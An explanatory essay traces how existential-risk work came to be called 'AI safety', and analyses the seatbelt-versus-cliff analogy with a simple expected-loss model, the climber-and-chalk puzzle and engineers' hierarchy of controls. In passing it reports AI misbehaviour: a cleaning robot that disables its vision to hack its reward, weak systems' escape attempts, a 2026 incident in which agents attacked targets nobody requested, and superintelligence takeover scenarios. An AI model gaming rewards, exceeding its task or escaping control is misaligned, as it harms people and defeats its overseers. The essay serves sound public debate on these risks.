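# Is "AI safety" the right name for work on existential risk? The naming debate and the seatbelt analogy

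## How existential-risk work came to be called AI safety

"AI safety" is a name for research and policy that aim to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm. Engineers who keep self-driving cars from crashing use the name, and so do people who want to keep AI from wiping out humanity. Those who worry about extinction have argued since about 2014, before the name had caught on, over whether "safety" is the right word for their work.

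An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term, includes futures that people would survive, such as one of deep and inescapable suffering. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI at the University of California, Berkeley, prefers to keep the term for extinction alone because, according to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), people can agree on what extinction is far more easily than on which futures would be just as bad. "Existential-risk work" is a neutral label for research, policy and campaigning meant to prevent AI from causing either kind of catastrophe.

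Superintelligence means AI, however it is built, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its makers or humanity intend. Whose goals it should pursue is a large question. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) allows that a system might be aligned with one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Existential-risk work rests on the claim that a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human interests might cause human extinction.

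### "Friendly AI"

The first name to stick was "Friendly AI". In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, its stated purpose on US tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky published a long document, *Creating Friendly AI*, in June 2001. He called an AI "Friendly" if its actions would, on the whole, benefit humanity. He proposed a machine whose main goal was to become friendlier, and which would revise its idea of friendliness as it learned from experience. The institute later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to the dangers such AI would pose. By 2013 it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

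In October of that year, five people met to discuss MIRI's strategy, and they still used the working term "Friendly AI". MIRI (2014) listed them as Yudkowsky, MIRI's executive director Luke Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two young Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Steinhardt and Amodei later co-wrote the 2016 paper that did much to establish the meaning of "AI safety". In MIRI's transcript, Muehlhauser was already comparing the institute's task to writing autopilot software, which engineers have to design for safety from the start.

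Muehlhauser soon argued in public for a new name. In *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"*, written around 2014, he complained that "Friendly AI" sounded whimsical for a serious research programme and might suggest that MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*. He considered half a dozen replacements and disliked "AGI safety" the least. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks.) Much of his reasoning was about audiences. People like being safe, he wrote, and governments like saying that they fund projects to keep the public safe. A commenter called Toby, who talked to parts of the British government about the risks of AGI, replied that using "Friendly AI" in those meetings would have seriously undermined the case.

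Yudkowsky objected to the term "safe AI" partly because he thought it misrepresented the problem, as though AI were fine apart from a few hazards that engineers could fix with an add-on. He believed almost any self-improving AI would be indifferent to human life unless its builders had given it something very close to human values from the start. He also thought the word "safe" had a bad reputation among technologists, who associated it with campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified food and heard in it a demand to spend "infinite money on infinitesimal risks". "Friendly AI" had the advantage of carrying no established associations.

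Muehlhauser replied that nobody takes "computer security" as a promise of perfect security. He conceded that "safety" might make people think of patches, but he thought newcomers could unlearn that later. A home-made term like "Friendly AI", he argued, was worse because it put off the brilliant researchers MIRI needed before they had heard any argument. He was also willing to shorten "AGI safety" to "AI safety" for listeners who did not know what AGI was, where being less specific did no harm.

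He seems to have been right about the old name. A reader commenting on *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* recalled that talk of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI had once made the scenario seem silly. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), praised by Bill Gates and Elon Musk, brought the subject to a much larger public, and a conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter on AI followed in 2015. "Friendly AI" faded as the audience grew. MIRI moved towards "alignment", and *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares, 2015) presented the aim as smarter-than-human systems "reliably aligned with human interests". Among machine learning researchers and the wider public, "safety" spread instead.

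### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, gave the name its technical content. Its six authors worked at Google Brain (Google's machine learning group), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents in machine learning systems, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. They noted in passing that public discussion often used "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of such accidents.

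An accident in this sense happens when a designer has a task in mind, but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot.

- The designer writes down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room has no reason to spare the vase in its path (a negative side effect). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision (reward hacking).
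- The designer knows the right objective but cannot check it often enough. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, yet it cannot ask the owner about every object (scalable oversight).
- The objective is right, but the learning goes wrong. A robot trying out mopping strategies may push a wet mop into an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift, a mismatch between training and use).

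*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions superintelligence mainly to set it aside. It says that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so can lead to speculation that lacks precision. It does expect its five problems to matter more as AI grows more capable. Olah (2016) made the same argument in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog, and called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

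It worked. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and a vocal critic of long-term worries about AI, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Eight years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still treated the list as a commonly cited taxonomy of the field.

### Was "safety" a euphemism?

David Krueger, an AI researcher who counts himself a long-time member of the existential-risk community, wrote in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026) that the community adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He views this as an effort to make existential concerns legitimate by broadening the subject to include things like "making self-driving cars not crash", and he cites *Concrete Problems* as an example of this broadening.

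Critch had made a similar observation six years earlier on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. In the transcript, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he recalled that people who cared about extinction used "AI safety" as "a euphemism for preventing human extinction risk". He was not sure that this had been a mistake. Before 2018, he said, computer scientists found it hard to talk about bad outcomes because for 50 years their grant applications had promised only benefits. By 2020, though, the euphemism was causing confusion. He had often heard people say that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety", which makes no sense to anyone who takes the words literally. *Concrete Problems*, he added, reads perfectly well to someone who finds existential risk ridiculous.

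Critch and Krueger wrote a research agenda together in 2020, so their accounts are not fully independent. Writing from the time partly supports them. Muehlhauser, who ran an institute devoted to superintelligence, said he wanted a name that researchers and officials would take seriously. But he was not trying to broaden the subject, since his first choice, "AGI safety", was narrower than "AI safety". His community also did not introduce the word "safety" to the field. By his account, AI researchers were already discussing "safe reinforcement learning" and "software system safety" without controversy.

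The motives behind *Concrete Problems* are less clear. Two months after it appeared, Amodei explained his interest in the subject in an interview, Conn's *Transcript: Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016). He began with two ordinary failures. Speech recognisers did well on unaccented American voices and terribly on accented ones, and a Google photo system had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, found them thought-provoking, and did not rule out their extreme scenarios. He said his difference with them was "more tactical". For reasons of scientific method, not public relations, he wanted problems that a researcher could test, learn from and test again.

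Chris Olah, Amodei's main co-author, later described the paper as almost "a kind of political project". He was speaking in a conversation recorded by Anthropic, the AI company that he and Amodei went on to help found. Many people did not take safety seriously, he said, so the plan was to collect problems that everyone would find reasonable and to recruit credible authors from several institutions. Olah talked to some 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support. He no longer thought that the paper had picked the right problems, but he valued it as a "consensus building exercise". Amodei gave a more casual account in the same conversation, saying that he had been putting off some other project and wanted to ground an abstruse subject in the machine learning of the day.

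These recollections can all be true. Someone who wants colleagues to take the dangers of powerful AI seriously has good reason to start with dangers they can test. Krueger is probably right that the wish for respectability helped "safety" become the accepted name. There is much less evidence that anyone intended the word to become as broad as it now is.

### Short-term and long-term safety

Because the name "AI safety" was so broad, for some years people divided it into "short-term safety", which covered the faults of existing systems, and "long-term safety", which covered superintelligence. The division mattered in 2016 because many AI researchers wanted to discuss only short-term safety. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched that summer's four White House symposia on AI and noticed that speakers often insisted long-term concerns could wait. The same speakers then described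 work on control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought was just as relevant to advanced AI. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had compared worrying about the long term to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The short-term and long-term labels did not fit the field's best-known paper. Olah called its five problems "long-term research questions" when he announced them, but two months later, in Conn's interview, Amodei agreed that the paper focused on shorter-term issues. Amodei also thought that reward hacking or side effects in a system more powerful than humans would lead to the sort of scenario Bostrom described, which made the distinction look rather artificial.

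Krueger found two further faults in the pair of terms. It grouped AI ethics (research on fairness, accountability, privacy and other social effects of AI) with work on car crashes, although the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other. It also implied that existential risk was far off. Krueger had never believed that, and he now thinks that AI capable of ending humanity may arrive within a few years. "Long-term safety" is the wrong description for anyone who shares that expectation, and the pair has dropped out of use.

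### Three complaints

Meanwhile, the term "AI safety" came to cover more kinds of work. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the 2016 focus on accidents with a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which also included monitoring AI systems and the safety of their surroundings, including cybersecurity threats that AI makes worse. The connotations of "alignment" have shifted too. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger called it the more popular term and the one more specific to existential risk. Recently a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

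People who work on existential risk now make three complaints about the name "AI safety": it is too mild, it groups together people with opposed aims, and it covers too many subjects.

The complaint that "safety" is too mild comes from the scale of the claimed danger. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, called their 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and "safety" conveys little of that danger because it also covers broken vases and misplaced mops. One researcher, in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, avoids the label over a related worry that people take it to mean that a useless but harmless AI would count as success, or that nobody may ever take a risk.

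"AI safety" is the usual name for the work of both people who want to build very powerful AI carefully and people who want nobody to build it. Soares, who is in the second group, argued for an international ban on research towards superintelligence in Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). Amodei, who is in the first, started a safety team at OpenAI that made language models larger as part of its work, and in the Anthropic conversation he still described safety and scaling up models as intertwined.

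In his own job, Krueger ran into the problem that "AI safety" covers a range of subjects. He and Yarin Gal were both research directors at the British government's AI institute. Gal described his field as AI safety but did not apply the narrower term "AI existential safety" to himself.

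## The seatbelt and the cliff: what the analogy says and where it fails

People who find "safety" too mild a word can borrow a comparison from Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI to a car. If the car only had faulty seatbelts and airbags, they would suggest pulling over out of caution, but they think it is "careening toward a cliff" and must stop.

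Yudkowsky and Soares were responding to a suspicion about their position rather than discussing the name of the field. Some readers suspect them of wanting a mathematical proof that a superintelligence will behave well before anyone may build one. They reply that no such proof is possible, because a proof describes a model of the world and the model may be wrong. Their example is the "rowhammer" attack on computer memory. An engineer might prove from the circuit diagram that a program cannot alter a certain memory cell without writing to it, but an attacker can still alter the cell by rapidly changing the cells on either side, which disturbs it electromagnetically. Yudkowsky and Soares also approve of taking justified risks, and they reject the phrase "tail risk" (a small chance of something very bad). They want AI companies to stop because they think a superintelligence built with present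 knowledge would kill everyone by default.

This becomes a complaint about the name only with two further assumptions. The first is that people take "safety" to mean devices like seatbelts, which make an activity less harmful while it continues. Yudkowsky thought so a decade earlier, when he objected that "safe AI" sounded like ordinary AI with an add-on, although safety engineers rank removing a hazard above guarding against it. The second is that a field's name should convey how drastic a remedy its members want. Someone could agree with the whole supplement and still consider safety a good reason to close a road. The complaint also depends heavily on whether there is a cliff, since someone who sees none has no reason to find the name too mild.

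### When stopping is worth the cost

The comparison bundles several claims together, and a little arithmetic separates them. Let *p* be the chance of disaster on the present course, and *d* the share of disasters that a protective device would prevent. Let *L* be the loss if disaster happens, and *c* the cost of stopping, including any benefits that the passengers give up. With the device fitted, the expected loss from driving on is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Stopping is the better choice when

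*p*(1 − *d*)*L* > *c*.

The table sets *L* at 1,000 and *c* at 50, in the same arbitrary units. The numbers are illustrative and estimate nothing about AI.

| Case | *p* | *d* | Expected loss from driving on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 0.0001 | 0.45 | 0.055 | Drive on |
| The cliff | 0.95 | 0.02 | 931 | Stop |
| A disputed middle | 0.10 | 0.50 | 50 | Break-even |

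In ordinary driving, the loss from stopping would be about 900 times the loss it avoids. At the cliff, the expected loss from driving on is nearly 19 times the loss from stopping. In the middle case the two are equal, so a small change in any of the numbers would make stopping better or worse than driving on.

*L* and *c* are the same in every row, so the seatbelt and cliff cases differ only in *p* and *d*. The analogy assumes values for both. Calling something a cliff puts *p* near 1, and a seatbelt does little for a car in free fall, which puts *d* near 0. The analogy won't persuade someone who disputes either value.

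The value of *d* can also change while *p* stays the same. With *p* still at 0.95, a device that prevented 95% of disasters would reduce the expected loss to 47.5, slightly less than the loss from stopping. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning and for several years one of the most alarmed people in the field, has in effect raised his estimate of *d*. Fortune (2026) reported that his optimism rose "by a big margin" in a year because he thinks his latest research points to a technical solution.

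The device reduces the expected loss by *pdL*, which is 0.045 in ordinary driving and 19 at the cliff. Even a seatbelt that fails 98 times in 100 at the cliff is therefore worth over 400 times more there than a seatbelt in ordinary driving, because disaster is so likely. Passengers who cannot get the driver to stop still have good reason to wear one. The analogy is a good argument against treating protective research as a substitute for stopping, but not against doing the research.

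The choice also depends on the size of *L*. At these values, stopping is the better choice once the remaining chance of disaster, *p*(1 − *d*), exceeds 5%. Many people would think extinction far more than 20 times as bad as giving up or postponing superintelligence, and for them the threshold is lower. But that would be an argument from a modest chance of an enormous loss, which Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not making.

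### Where AI differs from a car

Bengio has his own car analogy, in which the car is driving through fog. *AI development is like speeding in a car* (Lowey, 2024) reports that he told a conference in Montreal, "There might be a precipice behind that fog," and added that there was not enough scientific evidence to say whether there was one. *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* (Bengio, 2025) puts the car on a newly built mountain road with no signposts or guardrails, where a driver who takes a curve too fast may end up in a ditch or go over the edge. This version seems closer to what most researchers believe, and it also allows for accidents that people would survive.

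Uncertainty about whether there is a cliff is a weaker reason to drive on than it may seem. Suppose a driver thinks the road is probably ordinary but might lead to a cliff. With the values in the table, the expected loss reaches 50 once the chance of a cliff is about 5.4%. Soares reasons similarly in Bateman and Soares's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), a podcast interview. He noted that many of his colleagues put the chance that AI kills everyone at 25% or 30%, and said that if a bridge had a 25% chance of collapsing, a city would shut it and build a better one, whatever the benefits of keeping it open. He thinks that 25% is too low. Estimates from inside the companies can be higher. Mowshowitz's newsletter post *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at something like 40%, but warned that the figure was very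 approximate.

A driver in fog may need to slow down instead of stopping, but must be able to learn something by doing so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He thinks present models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Soares agrees that people can learn from weak systems, whose attempts to escape fail. Driving slowly likewise helps with bends that the driver can survive misjudging. But Soares worries about the first system strong enough to escape, because nobody gets a second try if the method for aligning it is wrong.

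The car in the supplement has one driver, whereas AI has several companies and at least two rival governments, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe that if any of them goes over the edge, everyone does. This changes the calculation for anyone who can stop only their own car. Suppose one company's withdrawal would lower *p* at the cliff from 0.95 to 0.90, which saves 49 units (0.05 × 0.98 × 1,000). If stopping alone still means giving up 50 units, a company that fully believes in the cliff should keep driving, even though everyone would gain greatly if all of them stopped.

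Anthropic has made a similar argument. In June 2026, according to Quartz (2026), the company called for a way to slow or pause AI development but declined to pause alone, since this would only change who leads. It wanted several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others. It also admitted that checking would be hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

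Critics dispute the premise that so little changes if one company stops. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by carrying on whatever the other does. He thinks that when the situation is dangerous enough, one company stopping makes it easier for the next to stop. In that case the withdrawal lowers *p* by much more than 0.05. Mowshowitz did not agree that the situation was that dangerous yet, though he was much less confident than he had been two weeks before. Soares puts his hopes in a treaty with monitoring. He told Bateman that no country has an interest in being the first to lose control of a superintelligence.

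Cars have brakes, but AI development may not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told CNN in June 2026 that when he looked down he saw "a gas pedal" and no brake. Four months earlier, his company had removed something like a brake when it dropped its pledge never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, doubted that the June statement was a genuine call to slow down.

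In November, though, Anthropic braked a little. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported, and said it would wait longer if its safety work had not gone well enough by January. Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. One company can evidently slow itself down for a time, though nobody has yet shown that all of them can stop.

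This objection concerns whether AI development can be stopped. It doesn't change *p*, because a car without brakes can still be heading for a cliff. Soares suspects that many of his colleagues who reject a halt think it is impossible, and would welcome one if it could happen. He cites the international ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as a case in which countries did stop together. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more guarded. It finds many precedents for efforts on the necessary scale where political will was strong, but is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation and treats international restraint as harder. If there is no way to stop yet, the natural reply is to build one, but that takes time, and AI development would continue in the meantime.

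The analogy leaves out the benefits that advanced AI might bring, which many people want, since nobody wants to reach the bottom of a cliff. In *Introducing LawZero*, his announcement of a nonprofit for safety research, Bengio puts something incredible at the top of the mountain in his own version of the story. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei considers losing AI's benefits by not building it a real harm.

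All of this belongs in *c*. Raising *c* tenfold, to 500, would settle the disputed middle in favour of driving on. It would not justify driving on for the driver at the cliff. That would require *c* to exceed 931, which means that going without superintelligence would have to be almost as bad as the disaster. Soares also thinks *c* is smaller than it looks. The treaty he wants would leave people with chatbots, self-driving cars and narrow medical AI that might yield miracle cures. And if people stop only for a while, most of the benefits are delayed rather than lost, though people who die in the meantime would miss them.

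The analogy leaves out steering, which Amodei's position depends on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he objects to thinking of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can see what happens inside them, and whether they hold back a model that looks wrong. With the right choices, he thinks, people can make the risks very small. He calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", but says he would stop if he no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely. He now wants to slow down as well as steer.

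Suppose that steering costs 10 units and halves *p*. In the disputed middle, the total is 35 (10 for steering and an expected loss of 25), which is better than either driving straight on or stopping. At the cliff, halving *p* leaves a total of about 476, and stopping is still much better. Steering would have to cut *p* from 95% to about 4% to beat it. The choice therefore depends on how well steering works. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts that it works well enough without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, but he does not believe that careful management and moderate caution will do the same for superintelligence.

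### When a seatbelt makes driving more dangerous

A safety device could also do harm if people respond to it by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. A driver who feels protected drives faster and loses some or all of the protection.

In this model, if fitting the device makes disaster *k* times as likely, the expected loss changes from *pL* to *kp*(1 − *d*)*L*, so the device does more harm than good once *k* exceeds 1/(1 − *d*). For a seatbelt with *d* at 0.45, the limit is 1.82, so belted drivers would have to have 82% more serious crashes to cancel the belt's benefit. The limit is much lower for a weak device. At the cliff, where *d* is 0.02, it is 1.02, and a rise in *p* from 95% to 97% is enough to cancel the benefit.

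The figure of 0.45 comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which estimates that a lap-and-shoulder belt cuts the risk of death for people in the front seats by about 45%. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that compulsory safety equipment in American cars had not lowered the overall death rate, because drivers had become more reckless and some of the harm had shifted to pedestrians. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared belt use and road deaths across American states and found that deaths fell as belt use rose. The benefit was smaller than the official estimate implied, but they found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly, which puts real seatbelts far below the limit of 1.82.

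Applying that result to AI would be rash. A seatbelt has a known effect on a common kind of accident, and people rarely buckle up in order to drive faster. In AI, the link between protection and speed is often deliberate. The pledge that Anthropic dropped would have allowed the company to train more powerful systems if it had better safety measures. That may be sensible if the measures work as well as their makers think, but it is dangerous if they don't. Nobody has measured *d* or *k* for AI.

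A name protects nobody directly, so its *d* is zero and its limit is 1. If the term "AI safety" makes some people complacent enough to build or allow more dangerous systems, it provides no direct protection to offset the added risk. The name could still help indirectly by attracting researchers and money, as Muehlhauser hoped when he argued for it.

### The climber and the chalk

Risk compensation requires somebody to become careless, but in *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe how a safety measure could do harm even if it works as intended and everyone stays careful. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Without it she will soon fall and break a few bones, but with it she will climb higher, and the fall may kill her. They say it would be wrong to hand her the chalk.

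Their argument against AI safety measures has the same structure and four premises.

- A safety failure will certainly occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of its first failure, because they postpone the failure while AI keeps improving.
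- We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and they ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion which premise they would give up. They do not extend the argument to safety measures in general. For example, sterilising a scalpel does not lead to more dangerous scalpels, and locking a door does not make burglars more skilled.

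The paper groups possible replies under three headings. "Optimists" deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues have several answers. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and physical devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety is also like hitting an ever smaller bullseye, while damage needs no aim. Using AI to improve safety does not escape the problem, they argue, since the balance between protective and destructive abilities would fluctuate, and a single bad moment could be enough. (Superman may usually be stronger than Lex Luthor, but the later Luthor first gets ahead, the worse the disaster.)

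"Mitigators" accept that the climber will fall and want to put a net under her. The paper replies that nets have the same weaknesses as other safety measures and that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it, just as throwing a stone into a pond is easy but smoothing out the ripples is hard. It concedes that handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber up and also give her something to grab as she fell, might be a great idea even though she would fall from higher.

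"Holists" think it is a mistake to look only at the first failure. Some say that a serious failure would teach people more, and others say that AI's benefits will outweigh even a final catastrophe. In the most interesting version, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you should, even though the first attack will then be the much bigger one on the town. Likewise, someone who is sure that AI will end in catastrophe may as well prevent the smaller disasters on the way. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody should be so sure, since a superintelligence might ignore people as people ignore ants. They add that AI that seems safe attracts more investment, so preventing small disasters could bring the large one closer.

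The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose that the early fall does 10 units of harm and the high fall does 1,000. If the chalk merely postpones the fall, it adds 990 units of harm. If it also gives the climber some chance of reaching the top, it is worth handing over once that chance exceeds 99%. But if the high fall is only twice as harmful as the early one, any chance above 50% is enough. The argument is therefore strong when failure is nearly certain and becomes much more harmful with time, and weak otherwise. Being sure that AI will one day kill 10,000 people is also very different from being sure that it will kill everyone, and the paper warns against the second kind of certainty.

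The paper mentions another limit in a footnote, which is that once a fall is fatal, climbing higher makes it no worse. Its reply is that AI might do worse things than kill everyone, such as torture people for ever. Someone concerned only with extinction should apply the argument to the lower part of the cliff, where it becomes a claim about the value of early, survivable failures.

A 2026 incident gives that claim some support. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, yet Amodei named the incident as one of two things that convinced him the industry must slow down. If better safeguards had kept such behaviour hidden until the agents were more capable, the lesson might have come only after much greater harm. But people learned from this failure because they detected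 and investigated it, which is itself safety work, so the comparison to chalk fits that kind of research poorly.

The onlooker in the story also never tells the climber to come down. Yudkowsky and Soares want the equivalent for AI, which is to stop. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow from their argument. If people can stop, the dilemma about chalk mostly goes away.

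### Brakes, red flags and a rocket engine

Other people have used vehicles to argue for different policies. In July 2023 Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's chief science adviser, compared regulation to brakes, saying that well-designed rules let "you go faster, once you know that you're in control", according to Fortune's *The White House's top A.I. official says regulation won't give China advantages* (2023). flyingpenguin's *No Brakes, No Speed*, a 2026 blog post, similarly argues that a race car with inspected brakes is quicker to build and drive than one without. This is true on a road with bends, where a driver who can slow down in time can safely go faster on the straights. But the argument assumes that the road leads somewhere worth going, and if it leads to a cliff, good brakes make speeding safe only if someone intends to use them.

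Opponents of regulation have also used the seatbelt analogy. RealClearMarkets (2023) argued that government cannot remove the risks of AI but can slow the innovation that will create AI's "seatbelt", and that lives will be lost as a result. In the model's terms, the argument is that *d* rises as the technology improves, so slowing the technology keeps *d* low. Cars did become safer this way, through decades of trial and error. This was possible because each crash killed a few people and left everyone else to improve the design, and Soares says that will not be true of superintelligence.

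The same difference weakens a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. AEI (2024) recalled the nineteenth-century rules that made a man with a red flag walk in front of every motor car. They held cars to walking pace when the main benefit of a car was its speed. The rules look absurd now because the danger was small and the precaution removed nearly all of the invention's value. People disagree about whether AI is in the same position.

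The cliff analogy is older than Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) compared colleagues who thought superintelligence would never arrive to a bus driver, with all of humanity on board, who admits to driving at full speed towards a cliff but promises that the bus will run out of petrol first. These colleagues had a low *p* because they doubted that AI would become capable enough to be dangerous. That position has become harder to hold as AI has improved, and today people more often disagree about whether AI development is heading for catastrophe and whether we could stop it in time.

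Another car analogy appeared in the summer of 2026, after many AI company employees signed an open letter calling for the means to "pace" AI development and people wondered how this differed from a pause. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, explained in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means keeping the brakes connected and not bolting on a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000, at least unless someone can turn it off. Dean Ball, one of the signatories, said that the slowdown he had in mind was temporary and would still leave AI advancing much faster than it already was. Soares wants AI development to stop, but he and Ball can both say they are in favour of brakes.

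## Does the word safety imply managing harm instead of preventing it?

Critics who find the word "safety" too mild are partly worried about how it affects which options people notice. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People ordinarily talk about the "safety" of an activity that is going to continue.
2. If someone builds a superintelligence with present methods, catastrophe is the expected result and not a rare accident.
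3. A field's name influences which options people consider.
4. So the name "AI safety" hides the option of not building superintelligence.

The conclusion needs only the premises about ordinary talk and about influence. The claim about catastrophe explains why it matters. For example, a phrase like "lawnmower safety" may make people forget that they could do without lawnmowers, but this does little harm. Experiments are needed to test whether names influence people in this way. The other two premises depend on what "safety" means and on how dangerous superintelligence would be.

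### How engineers define safety

Safety engineers do not assume that the activity will continue. In *Safety-III* (2026), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses, and lets the people with a stake in a system decide which losses are unacceptable. A hazard, such as a hospital giving a patient the wrong drug, is a state of the system that can lead to such a loss. The engineer's job is to eliminate hazards or, failing that, to control them.

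Some definitions of safety are absolute and others are relative. Leveson's slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, define safety as the absence of losses. The United Nations' civil aviation body prefers a relative definition, reproduced by Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, in which aviation is safe when its risks are controlled at an acceptable level. This gives some support to the complaint that "safety" implies managing harm, since it assumes that people will fly. But an airline that grounds a faulty aircraft satisfies both definitions, so even the relative one allows for preventing harm by not flying.

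Everyday usage is closer to the relative sense. *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2016) found that people often use "safe" in the comparative, which counts against reading it as all or nothing. A company can therefore correctly call a new model its safest yet even if the model is dangerous.

A low estimate of risk isn't enough for safety either. In *Analysing Safety*, Möller (2005) argued that defining safety as the opposite of risk leaves out gaps in knowledge. Suppose two bridges each have an estimated 1% chance of collapse, but the first estimate comes from a century of records and the second is a guess. On Möller's view, the second bridge is less safe. His doctoral thesis, *Safety and decision-making*, argued that common engineering principles make sense only as attempts to reduce uncertainty as well as risk. Builders who make a beam several times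 stronger than the expected load requires are partly guarding against failures nobody has thought of. This standard is demanding for superintelligence because well-informed people disagree widely about the danger.

### From elimination to respirators

Safety engineers also rank their methods, with removing the hazard first. *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide to workplace hazards from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists five kinds of action in order of preference. The right-hand column of the table is an illustration and not part of the guide.

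| Level | Workplace example | Possible counterpart for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Do not build it |
| Substitution | Print with plant-based inks instead of solvent-based ones | Build narrow systems for particular jobs, such as medical research |
| Engineering controls | Ventilation, barriers | Sealed computers, automatic shut-offs |
| Administrative controls | Training, job rotation, limits on access | Rules on who may use it, human review of its actions |
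| Personal protective equipment | Gloves, respirators | Hardened hospital networks, vaccine stockpiles |

Elimination comes first because it removes the hazard entirely. Substitution is next, but the replacement may also be dangerous. Electronics manufacturers, for example, stopped using the degreaser trichloroethylene because of its environmental effects. They switched to a similar solvent and then to Freon, which they also had to give up. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from workers, preferably without requiring them to do anything. Administrative controls change how people work. Protective equipment comes last because it helps only people who wear it correctly every time.

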